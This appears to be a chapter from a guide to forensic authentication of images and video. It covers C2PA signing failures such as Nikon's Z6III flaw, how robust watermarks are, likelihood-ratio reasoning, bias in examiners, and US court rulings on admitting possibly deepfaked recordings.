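In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera, mainly for news organizations and others who need a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* explains that he photographed a graphic with a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, moved the memory card to the signing camera, and used its multiple-exposure mode to merge the picture with a blank one. A public verification site accepted the result. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

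Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the forgeries still passed verification. Cameras that had not synchronized with Nikon's online service kept their certificates and could go on signing. The available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his forgeries failed.

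An examiner should therefore turn on revocation checking and record in the report the tool, its version and the list of trusted issuers used. If the tool could not obtain the certificate's status, the examiner should report that too.

Revocation also left honest photographers without proof of origin for their pictures from those weeks. An authority can sometimes avoid this, because C2PA allows it to revoke only some signatures, depending on their timestamps. If a thief steals a key on 1 June, signatures from May can remain valid. Nikon could not save the early pictures this way because the flaw had been there since the launch. According to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple's system can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. A revoked certificate is not evidence that a picture is fake, and the examiner can still use the memory card, the file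 structure and the sensor fingerprint.

Other failures followed Nikon's. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, and a forged video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera. A general error rate for signatures would be misleading, because forgeries depend on whether someone with the skill and a motive has attacked that kind of device. A valid signature is therefore stronger evidence in a minor insurance claim than in a case that interests an intelligence service.

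### Who uses provenance records

*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) names Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies using the C2PA standard. Sony also makes cameras that sign their pictures. In December 2026 it began offering photographers web reports of their verification results, for still pictures only, according to The Dead Pixels Society's *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (2026). Google Messages on Android now displays provenance records for pictures, videos and sound files that have them, according to Sood's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026).

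Apple criticizes C2PA-based systems for signing a picture only after software has processed it, because an attacker could replace the picture before it is signed. In Apple's mode, the sensor itself signs the raw pixel data. Apple's servers later turn this "digital negative" into a viewable picture and sign the result. The design looks stronger than signing in an app, but it is only three months old and the security claims are largely Apple's own. Gregory, who is generally favourable, notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud checks include one for photographed screens.

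Apple's system puts the same Apple signature on all finished pictures. This protects photographers, but it means an examiner can't use the signature to link a picture to Ben's phone. Once Apple has produced the viewable picture, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and purges it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it, so an examiner who wants the negative has to ask for it quickly.

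### Why a missing record proves little

Most genuine pictures never had a provenance record, and many that did have lost it. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt records when they resize or recompress a file. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) simulated this kind of processing. Before it, 99.8% of signed items passed verification, but none passed after recompression and cropping, or after re-encoding with settings that imitate social platforms.

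The zero follows from the design, because any change to the picture data breaks the match with the hash. It does not measure what real platforms do, since a platform could keep the record or sign its own smaller copy. To get a figure for one platform, an examiner can upload 50 signed files from a test account, download them and count the surviving records.

If 10% of the genuine pictures on a site still have a valid camera record and no synthetic picture does, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of 100/90, or about 1.1, in favour of a synthetic picture. A missing record is stronger evidence against a specific claim. If Ben says a file is the untouched original from a phone that signs every picture, the file should have a record, and he needs to explain why it doesn't.

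An examiner can sometimes recover a lost record if the signer stored a copy online. The signer may have hidden an identifying watermark in the picture, or the online service may search by the picture's general appearance. C2PA recommends that a person review matches based on appearance because they are only approximate. Even the right record cannot show that the platform copy is unaltered, because the copy's hash won't match the one in the record. If the record includes a thumbnail, the examiner can at least compare it with the copy.

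### How watermarks in pictures work

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive changes that destroy a provenance record. For Stable Signature, developers retrain the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it makes contains the same 48 hidden bits. A detector reads 48 bits from the disputed picture and counts how many match. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match about half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance of 36 or more matches is about 0.04%. Suppose the detector requires 36 matches to report a watermark. If recompression flips a tenth of the bits in a marked picture, about 43 still match and the detector finds the watermark easily. If it flips a quarter, about 36 match and the detector misses it nearly half the time.

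Two other methods, Tree Ring and Gaussian Shading, hide a pattern in the random noise the generator starts from. The 2026 simulation compared all three at thresholds meant to flag 0.1% of unmarked material.

| Method | Unprocessed | Recompressed or cropped | Remade by another AI model | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA signature | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Signature | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
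| Tree Ring | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |

These figures are best treated as rough. The material included videos from Sora and Veo 2, which are closed commercial models. Adding any of the three watermarks requires access to a generator's internal workings, so it is hard to see how outsiders could have marked those videos.

At face value, finding a Gaussian Shading watermark in a recompressed picture favours the marked generator over a camera by a likelihood ratio of 86.2/0.1, or about 860. Not finding the watermark favours the camera by a factor of only about 7, or 1.3 if someone may have tried to remove it. Not finding it also does nothing to exclude a generator that uses no watermark, or one whose watermark the examiner's tool can't read.

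A positive result can also come from a real photograph, because some editing tools add a watermark after changing a small part of the image. A dishonest person can therefore add a watermark to discredit a genuine picture, just as they can add a metadata label. Google opened its SynthID Detector, which looks for the company's own watermark, to general use in October 2026 (ケータイ Watch, *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供*, 2026). An examiner who validates the detector should test it on real photographs with minor AI edits.

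### A courtroom test of text watermarks

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, measured three text watermarks against the *Daubert* factors, which US federal judges use to assess scientific evidence, and against a NIST guide to collecting, examining, analysing and reporting digital evidence. One of the three, KGW, uses each word to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red", then nudges the language model towards green. (It actually works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If half of all tokens are green by chance, a text with *g* green tokens out of *T* scores

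*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

and the detector flags anything above 4. A text of 50 tokens needs 40 green ones, or 80%. A text of 500 needs only 295, or 59%, so a slight preference for green is much easier to detect in a long text.

| Watermark | Marked texts missed | Unmarked texts flagged | Paraphrases that lost a detected watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
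| Unigram | 25 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text (open version) | 24 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that each method met only two of the five factors, testability and peer review. They found that none had a stable error rate or forensic standards, and that each was only partially accepted. They also scored each method out of 60. Unigram got 40, enough to be rated "conditionally" ready, although it had missed 25 of its 30 watermarked texts. They sensibly present this as a warning about scorecards.

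The study's evidence is weaker than it looks, because every text was only about 50 tokens long, which helps to explain the misses, and the 100 KGW paraphrases came from just nine texts. Removing a watermark by paraphrasing a flagged text doesn't explain how it got into the original, so the defence lawyer whom Tamim and Khan imagine doing this would not undermine the prosecution's evidence. Because paraphrasing can remove a watermark, a missing one is nearly worthless as evidence, but the value of a detected one depends on the false positive rate. KGW flagged none of 237 unmarked texts, so its false positive rate is probably below 1.6%, and a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 19. For the open version of SynthID-Text, the ratio would be under 4.

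None of these rates applies to pictures or sound. A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than 50 tokens of text, and two of the three picture watermarks survived more than half the time when another model remade the picture. Examiners should validate a picture or sound watermark the same way they would validate a detector.

### Combining signatures, watermarks and attestation

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose combining signatures and watermarks with zero-knowledge attestation, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an item. The proof reveals neither the model's internal settings nor the prompt, but it still requires a lot of computation for large generators. In the researchers' simulation, the combination identified 92.1% of items after recompression or cropping, compared with 86.2% for the best single method.

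For domestic courts, they calculate a score from the results for the signature (*s*), watermark (*w*) and attestation (*a*), each between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (1 − 0.6*s*)(1 − 0.3*w*)(1 − 0.1*a*)

The paper then treats score/(1 − score) as a likelihood ratio and requires at least 10. Even if all three results are perfect, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.748 and the ratio is only about 3, so no evidence could qualify. Yet the results table lists recompressed items as admissible. The ratio is also not a true likelihood ratio, because it does not compare how probable the findings are under two explanations.

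Using several kinds of evidence is still a good idea, because a forger who strips out a signature may leave the watermark. An examiner can do this without the formula by reporting each result with its own error rates. The proposal is mainly useful for proving that a generator made something, because a genuine photograph should have no AI watermark or attestation, leaving only the camera's signature as evidence.

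### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. People who use these systems to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, providers of systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to start marking.

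California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is feasible, and must offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, so Tamim and Khan's results say little about compliance with it. A later law, AB 853, moved the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added two duties:

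- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and must not knowingly strip it out.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to include such data.

Lawmakers have changed some of these dates once, so anyone citing them in a report should check the current text. The platform duty could help more records survive uploading. But a missing mark will remain weak evidence that a picture is genuine, because people can use generators that ignore these laws.

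### Keeping a signature verifiable for decades

Courts and historians may need to check a recording long after it was made. In 2000, a National Archives committee was still reviewing evidence from a Watergate tape recorded 28 years earlier.

Suppose a camera signs a picture in 2026, its certificate expires in 2028, and the picture becomes evidence in 2041. Without a trusted timestamp, nobody can tell whether the signature dates from 2026 or was forged in 2040 with a leaked key. A timestamp from 2026 lets the verifier confirm that the certificate was still valid then. C2PA also recommends storing proof that nobody had revoked the certificate.

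According to C2PA's guidance, records can be validated indefinitely, even after certificates expire, but this is true only while the underlying cryptography remains unbroken. If someone finds a way in 2035 to calculate private keys from public ones, a forger can sign a new fake and date it 2026. If the timestamp authority used an equally weak method, the forger can fake the timestamp too.

The remedy is to renew the evidence before 2035. An archive hashes the picture, its record and the old timestamp together, and has an authority sign the resulting hash and the date using a stronger method. In 2041 the new timestamp shows that the old signature existed when nobody could have forged it. A renewal in 2036 would be useless, because by then a forger could have obtained a new timestamp for a forged signature too. One timestamp can cover a list of thousands of hashes, so renewal takes little work.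 The internet standard Evidence Record Syntax has described the procedure since 2007.

The security of provenance signatures became a more urgent concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms in the statement, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge provenance signatures. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

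Newer signature methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. An archive can protect itself by getting two timestamps that rely on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

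## Weighing the findings and wording the conclusion

An examination may produce half a dozen findings, such as a detector's flag, a file structure that fits the phone, and consistent shadows. The examiner must weigh them together and word the conclusion so that a court won't misread it.

### Combining two findings

The examiner begins by listing the explanations that people in the case propose. For Ben's warehouse clip, one side might say that his phone recorded it as it stands, and the other that someone used AI to replace the face of the man in it. The examiner then gives each finding a likelihood ratio. If the findings are independent, the examiner multiplies the ratios.

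Suppose the rest of the evidence puts the odds that someone replaced the face at 1 to 50. A detector flags the clip, which has a ratio of 20 in favour of replacement, and the picture noise is unusually smooth, which has a ratio of 5. The new odds are

1/50 × 20 × 5 = 2

or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

Two findings are independent in this sense if, among genuine clips, those with one finding are no more likely than the rest to have the other, and the same is true among altered clips. Sending a clip through a messaging service can make the findings dependent, because the service's recompression may both smooth the noise and trigger the detector. The table uses invented test results.

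| Finding | Genuine clips | Clips with a replaced face | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flag | 4% | 80% | 20 |
| Smooth noise | 16% | 80% | 5 |
| Both, if independent | 0.64% | 64% | 100 |
| Both, if every flagged clip also has smooth noise | 4% | 80% | 20 |

In the last row, the smooth noise adds nothing to the flag, so the odds are 20 to 50 and the probability is 29%. The probability falls further if the examiner knows that the disputed clip went through the service. The 4% of genuine clips with both findings may be the ones the service recompressed. If so, nearly any clip from the service would have both findings, so the ratio would be about 1 and the probability would stay at about 2%.

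### Two detectors on one picture

Ali's test of detectors contains enough data to measure this overlap. A flag from one of the open detectors had a ratio of about 5.1 in favour of a synthetic picture, and a flag from another had a ratio of about 14.4. Multiplying the two gives 73, but the published counts imply a ratio of only about 42 when both detectors flag a picture.

| First detector | Second detector | Likelihood ratio |
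|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | About 42 in favour of synthetic |
| Flags | Does not flag | About 1 |
| Does not flag | Flags | About 2.6 in favour of synthetic |
| Does not flag | Does not flag | About 17 in favour of genuine |

The second row matters most in practice. An examiner who ran both detectors but reported only the first one's flag would be claiming a ratio of 5 for results that have no value as evidence when taken together.

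Ali compares corroboration between detectors to Scots criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. These detectors are a little less independent than the comparison suggests, because they share some of their mistakes. All the synthetic pictures also came from X and all the genuine ones from Flickr, so the detectors' agreement may partly reflect which site a picture came from. A detector and a shadow analysis should provide better corroboration, because recompression that causes detector errors is unlikely to move a shadow.

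### The European scale

ENFSI's guideline for evaluative reporting (2015) sets four requirements for a forensic opinion. The examiner must compare rival explanations (balance), leave their probability to the court (logic), be able to defend the opinion under cross-examination (robustness), and make the reasoning visible in the file and the report (transparency). The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) states that the institute has used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010.

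ENFSI gives this scale as an example:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

Laboratories may choose other words and steps, but each should use one scale for all its disciplines. The examiner must work out the ratio first and then look up the words for it. The boundaries are rough, since ratios of 999 and 1,001 mean much the same.

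ENFSI also recommends estimating the probability of each possible result before the examination. An examiner who has written down that a genuine clip has a 4% chance of triggering the detector can't decide afterwards that a flag is normal for a genuine clip.

Another of its rules is not to replace the real question with an easier one when the real one is difficult. If the dispute is whether someone staged a video, a sensor match with a ratio of 40,000 is irrelevant, but a jury might take "very strong support" as an answer to the question about staging.

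### Objections to the numbers

Many practitioners ask where the numbers would come from. Sunde and Franqueira (2023), in *Adding transparency to uncertainty*, report criticism that digital forensics rarely has the data to calculate a ratio, and that the approach ignores dependencies between items of evidence. They propose a method without numbers, in which the examiner grades each piece of evidence on its credibility and its relevance to each competing explanation.

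The second criticism applies only to careless use, since an examiner can ask how probable the second finding is once the first is known. The first is more serious. ENFSI's reply is that experience can supply a probability if the examiner discloses its basis, and that the examiner should try other plausible values to see how much the ratio changes. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator is stricter in its guidance of January 2026:

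- With good, relevant data, the examiner reports a number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more.
- With limited data that another expert can inspect, the examiner reports a range such as "between ten and one hundred", along with the verbal equivalent.
- With nothing but personal experience, the examiner describes the strength in words and warns that other experts may differ.

This seems the better rule, because a figure of 20 looks the same whether it came from 500 test clips or a hunch. People who examine recordings also have less excuse than most for lacking data, because they can make 100 test clips in a few days, which nobody can do with bloodstains from a real assault.

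The other common objection is that jurors won't understand a likelihood ratio. Researchers have not settled how best to explain one. ENFSI warns that readers may take "weak support" for one explanation as support for the other, and asks examiners to add a comment where that could happen. The Regulator recommends a standard paragraph explaining that the ratio does not show which explanation is more likely to be true. But the traditional wording is no clearer, because an examiner can call a finding "consistent with" a genuine recording when it is just as consistent with a fake.

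### A shirt match put at 1 in 650 billion

In 2002 prosecutors charged Wilbert McKreith with robbing eight banks in Florida. Richard Vorder Bruegge, an FBI image examiner, told the jury that a plaid shirt from McKreith's house was the one the robber wore in surveillance pictures. He said that only 1 in 650 billion shirts would match so well by chance, "give or take a few billion", according to ProPublica's 2019 article *With Photo Analysis, FBI Lab Continues Shaky Forensic Science Practices*.

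The plaid repeated every 3.5 inches and the examiner measured in tenths of an inch, so he gave any particular alignment at a seam a 1 in 35 chance. He rounded this to 1 in 30 and multiplied it across eight seams, which gives odds of about 1 in 656 billion (30⁸). The rounding slightly favoured McKreith, since 35⁸ is more than 2 trillion, although ProPublica treats it as a flaw.

The arithmetic is correct if every alignment is equally likely and the seams are independent. Vorder Bruegge had visited shirt factories and believed that workers did not try to line up the pattern. But nobody had studied how lines meet on such shirts, and there was no database of them. Factories cut hundreds of layers of cloth at once. If workers sewed each shirt from pieces of a single layer, the cutting layout would fix how the lines met, and hundreds of shirts might match at all eight seams. Measuring a few hundred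 shirts of that design would have tested both assumptions.

He also testified that three matching seams were enough for him, because 30³ is 27,000 and the manufacturer had made no more than about 18,000 of the shirts. Even on his own assumptions, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the other 17,999 would match at three seams.

He had written in his report that the pictures from one robbery were too poor to identify the shirt, yet in court he explained how he had matched it. The jury convicted McKreith of seven robberies, and McKreith is serving a 92-year sentence. There was other circumstantial evidence against him, and ProPublica did not find that he was innocent.

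### Jeans, faces and hands

The FBI unit had used similar methods on other clothing, faces and hands for decades. In 1999 Vorder Bruegge published an article arguing that the wear marks on a pair of jeans form a unique "barcode", while acknowledging that the method was not validated. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid later tested the method on more than 200 pairs. ProPublica's *A Key FBI Photo Analysis Method Has Serious Flaws, Study Says* reports that when they limited false matches to 1 in 10,000, it found less than 30% of the true matches.

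Those figures give a match a likelihood ratio of up to 3,000, which makes it useful evidence, while a failure to match has almost no evidential value. But Nightingale and Farid photographed flattened seams in good light. Nobody knows the ratio for a robber's trousers filmed by a bank camera, and it is probably much lower.

Examiners comparing hands had trouble with the first step, marking the creases and freckles. In a US military study, trained examiners marked different features each time they looked at the same picture, and were no more consistent than students. In 2017 three FBI examiners and three interns marked pictures of Vorder Bruegge's own left hand, with similarly poor results. The evidence on faces is mixed. Students in another study could not mark facial blemishes consistently, but a 2018 federal study found that professionals matched faces more accurately than untrained students.

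An FBI comparison of faces contributed to the wrongful arrest of Steve Talley for robbery in Colorado. It listed similarities in the head, jaw, moles and ears and concluded that the robber "appears to be Talley", according to The Intercept's *How a Facial Recognition Mismatch Can Ruin Your Life* (2016). That wording doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was or include any alternative, such as another man of similar build and colouring, who might share most of those features.

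The FBI declined ProPublica's requests for interviews. In a statement, it said that its techniques differed from those in the critical studies, and that its examiners had never relied on the techniques in those studies "because they have been demonstrated to be unreliable". ProPublica found that the unit's own articles and presentations described essentially the same practices. The FBI did not address the inaccurate testimony and declined to comment on the jeans study.

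### How case information affects examiners

Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to a finding changes what an examiner sees or concludes. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested for it by giving 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same computer evidence file and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. They also told one group that the suspect had confessed, gave a second a weaker hint of guilt, gave a third information suggesting innocence, and gave a control group nothing more. They counted how many of 11 traces each examiner found.

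None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11, and about a quarter of the examiners found four or fewer. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the innocence group found the fewest and the weak-guilt group the most. The group that knew of a confession did about as well as the control group, so more suspicion did not simply lead to more findings. Examiners with identical information also disagreed with one another, so hiding the context from them would solve only part of the problem. On a measure of agreement where anything below 0.667 is inadequate, the best group scored 0.51.

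Like other context, a detector's score can influence judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a robber's face with three candidates, each shown with a software score that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 at 4.21 out of 7 for similarity to the robber, and the one with a score of 84 at 3.20. The scores did not affect whom participants finally identified, and the participants were not trained examiners. Still, looking for odd shadows before running the detector is an easy precaution.

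### Disclosing information in stages

Sequential disclosure lets examiners have the information they need without seeing all of it at the start. For a disputed video, a laboratory could proceed like this:

1. A case manager gives the examiner only the clip and the competing explanations.
2. The examiner studies the clip and records the findings.
3. The examiner receives the reference recordings and compares them with the clip.
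4. The examiner sees detector scores and any remaining relevant information last. Revising an earlier finding is allowed, but the notes must show what changed and why.

A second examiner then repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion. The Forensic Science Regulator considers this better evidence of consistency than an open check, in which the reviewer may simply agree with a colleague. A second examination should also catch oversights. If each examiner independently misses a given trace 40% of the time, both will miss it 16% of the time. However, repeating the work will not catch a fault in a tool they both use.

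Context may make examiners more accurate, as some people argue, but the court then counts the same evidence twice. If a confession has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the examiner lets it raise the ratio for the video from 5 to 50, the court will multiply 10 by 50 and get 500, when the combined ratio should be only 50. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis by Bill Thompson showing that when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

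### Three conclusions about one video

Suppose the police have only a copy of Ben's clip from a messaging service, and the defence says that someone used AI to replace the man's face. An examiner who overclaims might write:

> The video is authentic. I found no manipulation, and I am 99.9% certain that it shows the defendant at the warehouse on 3 May.

No test in the case could support that percentage, and the examiner has also answered questions about identity, place and date that the work didn't address. A more timid examiner might write:

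> The video is consistent with an authentic recording. However, manipulation cannot be excluded.

This is true of almost any recording, so it doesn't help the court. A useful conclusion takes more space:

> I compared two explanations: that nobody replaced the man's face, and that someone did so with one of the three AI programs I tested. I found no change in compression around the face, and the detector's score was below its threshold. I then sent 50 genuine and 50 altered clips through the same messaging service. I got both results for 44 of the genuine clips and 11 of the altered ones, so they are about four times as probable if nobody replaced the face. With so few clips, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 7. This is weak support for the first explanation. It does not mean that the clip is probably genuine, which depends on the other evidence. My findings do not show who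 the man is, or when or where the clip was made. A program I did not test might leave fewer traces. I would reconsider if I received the original file from the phone, or if the defence named a different program.

The examiner counted how often the two results occurred together to avoid assuming that they were independent. Suppose that, counted separately, the first result occurred in 49 genuine and 20 altered clips, and the second in 45 genuine and 15 altered clips. Multiplying the two ratios (49/20 and 45/15) would have given about 7 instead of 4.

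### When to report "inconclusive"

"Inconclusive" is the right answer when the findings are about equally probable under both explanations, when the copy is too poor to examine, or when nobody has tested the method on similar material and the examiner has no sound basis for an estimate. The report should specify which reason applies, because a better copy would solve only the second problem. If nobody has proposed an alternative and the examiner can't formulate a reasonable one, ENFSI allows the examiner to describe the findings but not to state their value.

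If the examiner can predict that every possible result would have a likelihood ratio near 1, the Forensic Science Regulator wants the examiner to tell the client at the planning stage, which saves the cost of the examination.

The word is wrong for evidence that is merely weak. A ratio of 4 won't decide a case alone, but it could matter alongside a witness and a phone record. An examiner also shouldn't use the word to avoid reporting a result the client won't like.

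A test that gives no answer can still be informative, and ENFSI counts "no result" as a finding. If a detector returns no score for 30% of altered clips but only 10% of genuine ones, a missing score has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of alteration.

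## Proving in court that a recording is genuine

An examiner's conclusion matters little if the judge keeps the recording from the jury. The test American judges use to admit a recording is much easier to pass than the examiner's own, and in 2026 judges disagreed openly about whether it is still strict enough.

### What Rule 901 requires

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied with small changes, governs authentication. The proponent (the party offering the recording) must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what the proponent claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find that it is probably genuine. A judge who sees a 30% chance that it is genuine must still treat it as authenticated if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%. Other rules, such as the one against hearsay, may still keep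 the recording out. If it is admitted, the opponent can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides whether it is genuine.

The rule lists several ways to meet this standard. These matter most for recordings:

- **A witness with knowledge.** Ben testifies that he filmed the warehouse on 3 May and that the clip shows what he saw. That is enough, although a forger willing to commit perjury could say the same about a fake.
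- **A familiar voice.** Anyone who has heard the speaker before can identify the voice, as Walburn did in *Burnley v. Valentin*.
- **Distinctive characteristics.** The contents of a recording, taken together with the circumstances, can point to its source.
- **A reliable process.** If nobody watched the events, someone can explain how the camera system works and show that it produces accurate results. Lawyers call this the silent-witness theory. The State Bar of Wisconsin notes that such video gets more scrutiny because no witness can confirm that it is accurate.

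Authenticating a message usually takes two steps, according to *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence* (2026), a teaching paper from North Carolina. A witness first confirms that the screenshot matches the message on the device, and the party offering the message then presents evidence of who wrote it. Ana could complete the first step by testifying that she took the screenshot of Ben's threat on her own phone. To show that Ben wrote it, she would need more evidence, such as a detail in the message that only Ben knew.

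Courts sometimes admit a recording with very little proof that it is genuine. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, the trial judge had admitted video from a home security camera without any testimony about the type of camera or how it worked. The police got the footage from a relative of a possible suspect and did not check it against the server. It had gaps of up to 22 minutes, and the moment when a car ran over the victim was missing. In July 2026 the appeals court declined to rehear the case. A dissent argued that AI should make courts stricter about such evidence, but its best point applies even without AI. Someone can mislead a jury with a genuine recording by leaving out part of it, so the gaps needed an explanation.

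### Certificates for files and copies

Since December 2017, a proponent has been able to replace some of this testimony with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a phone's log of when it saved a video, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person who made the copy typically certifies that its hash matches the original's. Under both rules, the proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice before trial and a chance to inspect the material.

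These certificates save the cost of bringing a technician to court to confirm something nobody seriously disputes. A certificate under Rule 902(14) relies on a hash, which shows only that the copy matches the original file, so the opposing party can accept the certificate and still dispute everything the clip shows.

### Matter of M.S.

FBI agents searched the computer of a man in Syracuse, New York, whom the court calls B.W., and found three video clips with timestamps from the summer of 2019. The clips appeared to show another man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter. B.W. told an agent that he had hacked into a security camera and saved them. Erie County brought child-protection proceedings against the mother and her partner. The clips were its only evidence of abuse. The Family Court admitted them and found that both adults had abused the girl, the mother by failing to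 protect her.

The county had some evidence that the clips were genuine. The mother had identified her daughter and her partner in screenshots. A police investigator testified that the living room matched. The FBI agent said he had noticed nothing that suggested tampering. In February 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled 4 to 3 that this was not enough and dismissed the case.

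Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, relied on *Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a video of a shop robbery. The shop's owner had given the tape to the police within two weeks but died before the trial, and an officer confirmed that it showed the shop's layout. The court found that foundation inadequate. Wilson considered the county's foundation even weaker. B.W. faced prosecution, never testified, and had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered. About two and a half years passed before the FBI found the clips. Nobody had asked the agent whether he had examined them for tampering or knew how to. Wilson also wrote that deepfakes have made matching the room in a video to a real room "a more suspect form of authentication", because fabricated videos often use real details of real places.

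Judge Troutman, joined by the other two dissenters, objected that nobody had said "deepfake" in the Family Court. The mother's lawyer had argued only that the clips might be "heavily altered". Troutman also asked who could authenticate such a video in future, since an abuser would not do it and a child should not have to. She cited a 2020 article estimating that there were only a handful of qualified experts, who could charge high fees, and she thought most local child-protection agencies probably could not afford them.

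Judge Singas added that nobody could have made these clips by 2022, when the police obtained them. She cited research systems that generated video no larger than 128 by 128 pixels. Wilson replied that free deepfake tools had been available since 2017. Both are right, but they were describing different kinds of programs. The tools Wilson had in mind mostly put a new face on existing footage. To use one here, B.W. would have needed footage of two other people doing the same things in what looked like the same room.

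Wilson's point about the room is sound. B.W. had watched a great deal of footage from that camera, so a clip he had altered would show the right sofa just as a genuine one would. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But the police also found objects from the clips in a locked bedroom that had no camera, and it is hard to see why a stranger inventing abuse would have included them. The majority has no good answer to this. They treat the likelihood of alteration as irrelevant because the county had the burden of laying a foundation and hadn't done so.

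The dissenters therefore have the better argument about whether the clips were probably genuine, but the county's failure was avoidable. The police had seized the man's computers and cameras, yet the county offered no evidence from them. An examiner could have recorded reference clips on the same camera and compared their file structure with that of the disputed clips. It may now be too late for that, because the Family Court had the videos destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked the Court of Appeals to hear her case.

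### State v. Amyda

In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court took a different approach to a video with an even less certain history. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). She recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the hand of the defendant, Max Amyda. The police never found the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history.

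Amyda argued that authentication required a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The court unanimously disagreed. Iowa's rule uses the same standard as the federal rule. Hruska describes this burden as "not high", and the woman's detailed identification met it.

Amyda also relied on the best-evidence rule, which lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question and upheld the conviction.

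The woman's testimony is strong evidence against the suggestion that the video showed other people. It is weaker against the suggestion that someone with pictures of her and Amyda generated the video, because a forger might well have included the room and the tattoo. She had been asleep, so she could not confirm the event. If Amyda had produced evidence of such a forgery, the woman's identification would have done little to rebut it.

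The same video might have failed in New York, where *Patterson* requires a witness to the events, someone responsible for the equipment, or testimony that the video accurately shows what was in front of the camera. New York has no equivalent of the Federal Rules of Evidence and already applied a stricter test to video in 1999, so the difference does not come mainly from AI. The cases also differ because the woman in *Amyda* testified in court and the people in the *M.S.* videos did not.

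### Mendones and the exhibits nobody could test

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the California case with the old iPhone metadata, Judge Victoria Kolakowski had a genuine video of the supposed witness for comparison. She found that the woman in two other exhibits had a different accent and gestures, and her mouth did not match the words. Another picture showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera, and Kolakowski concluded that somebody had added him.

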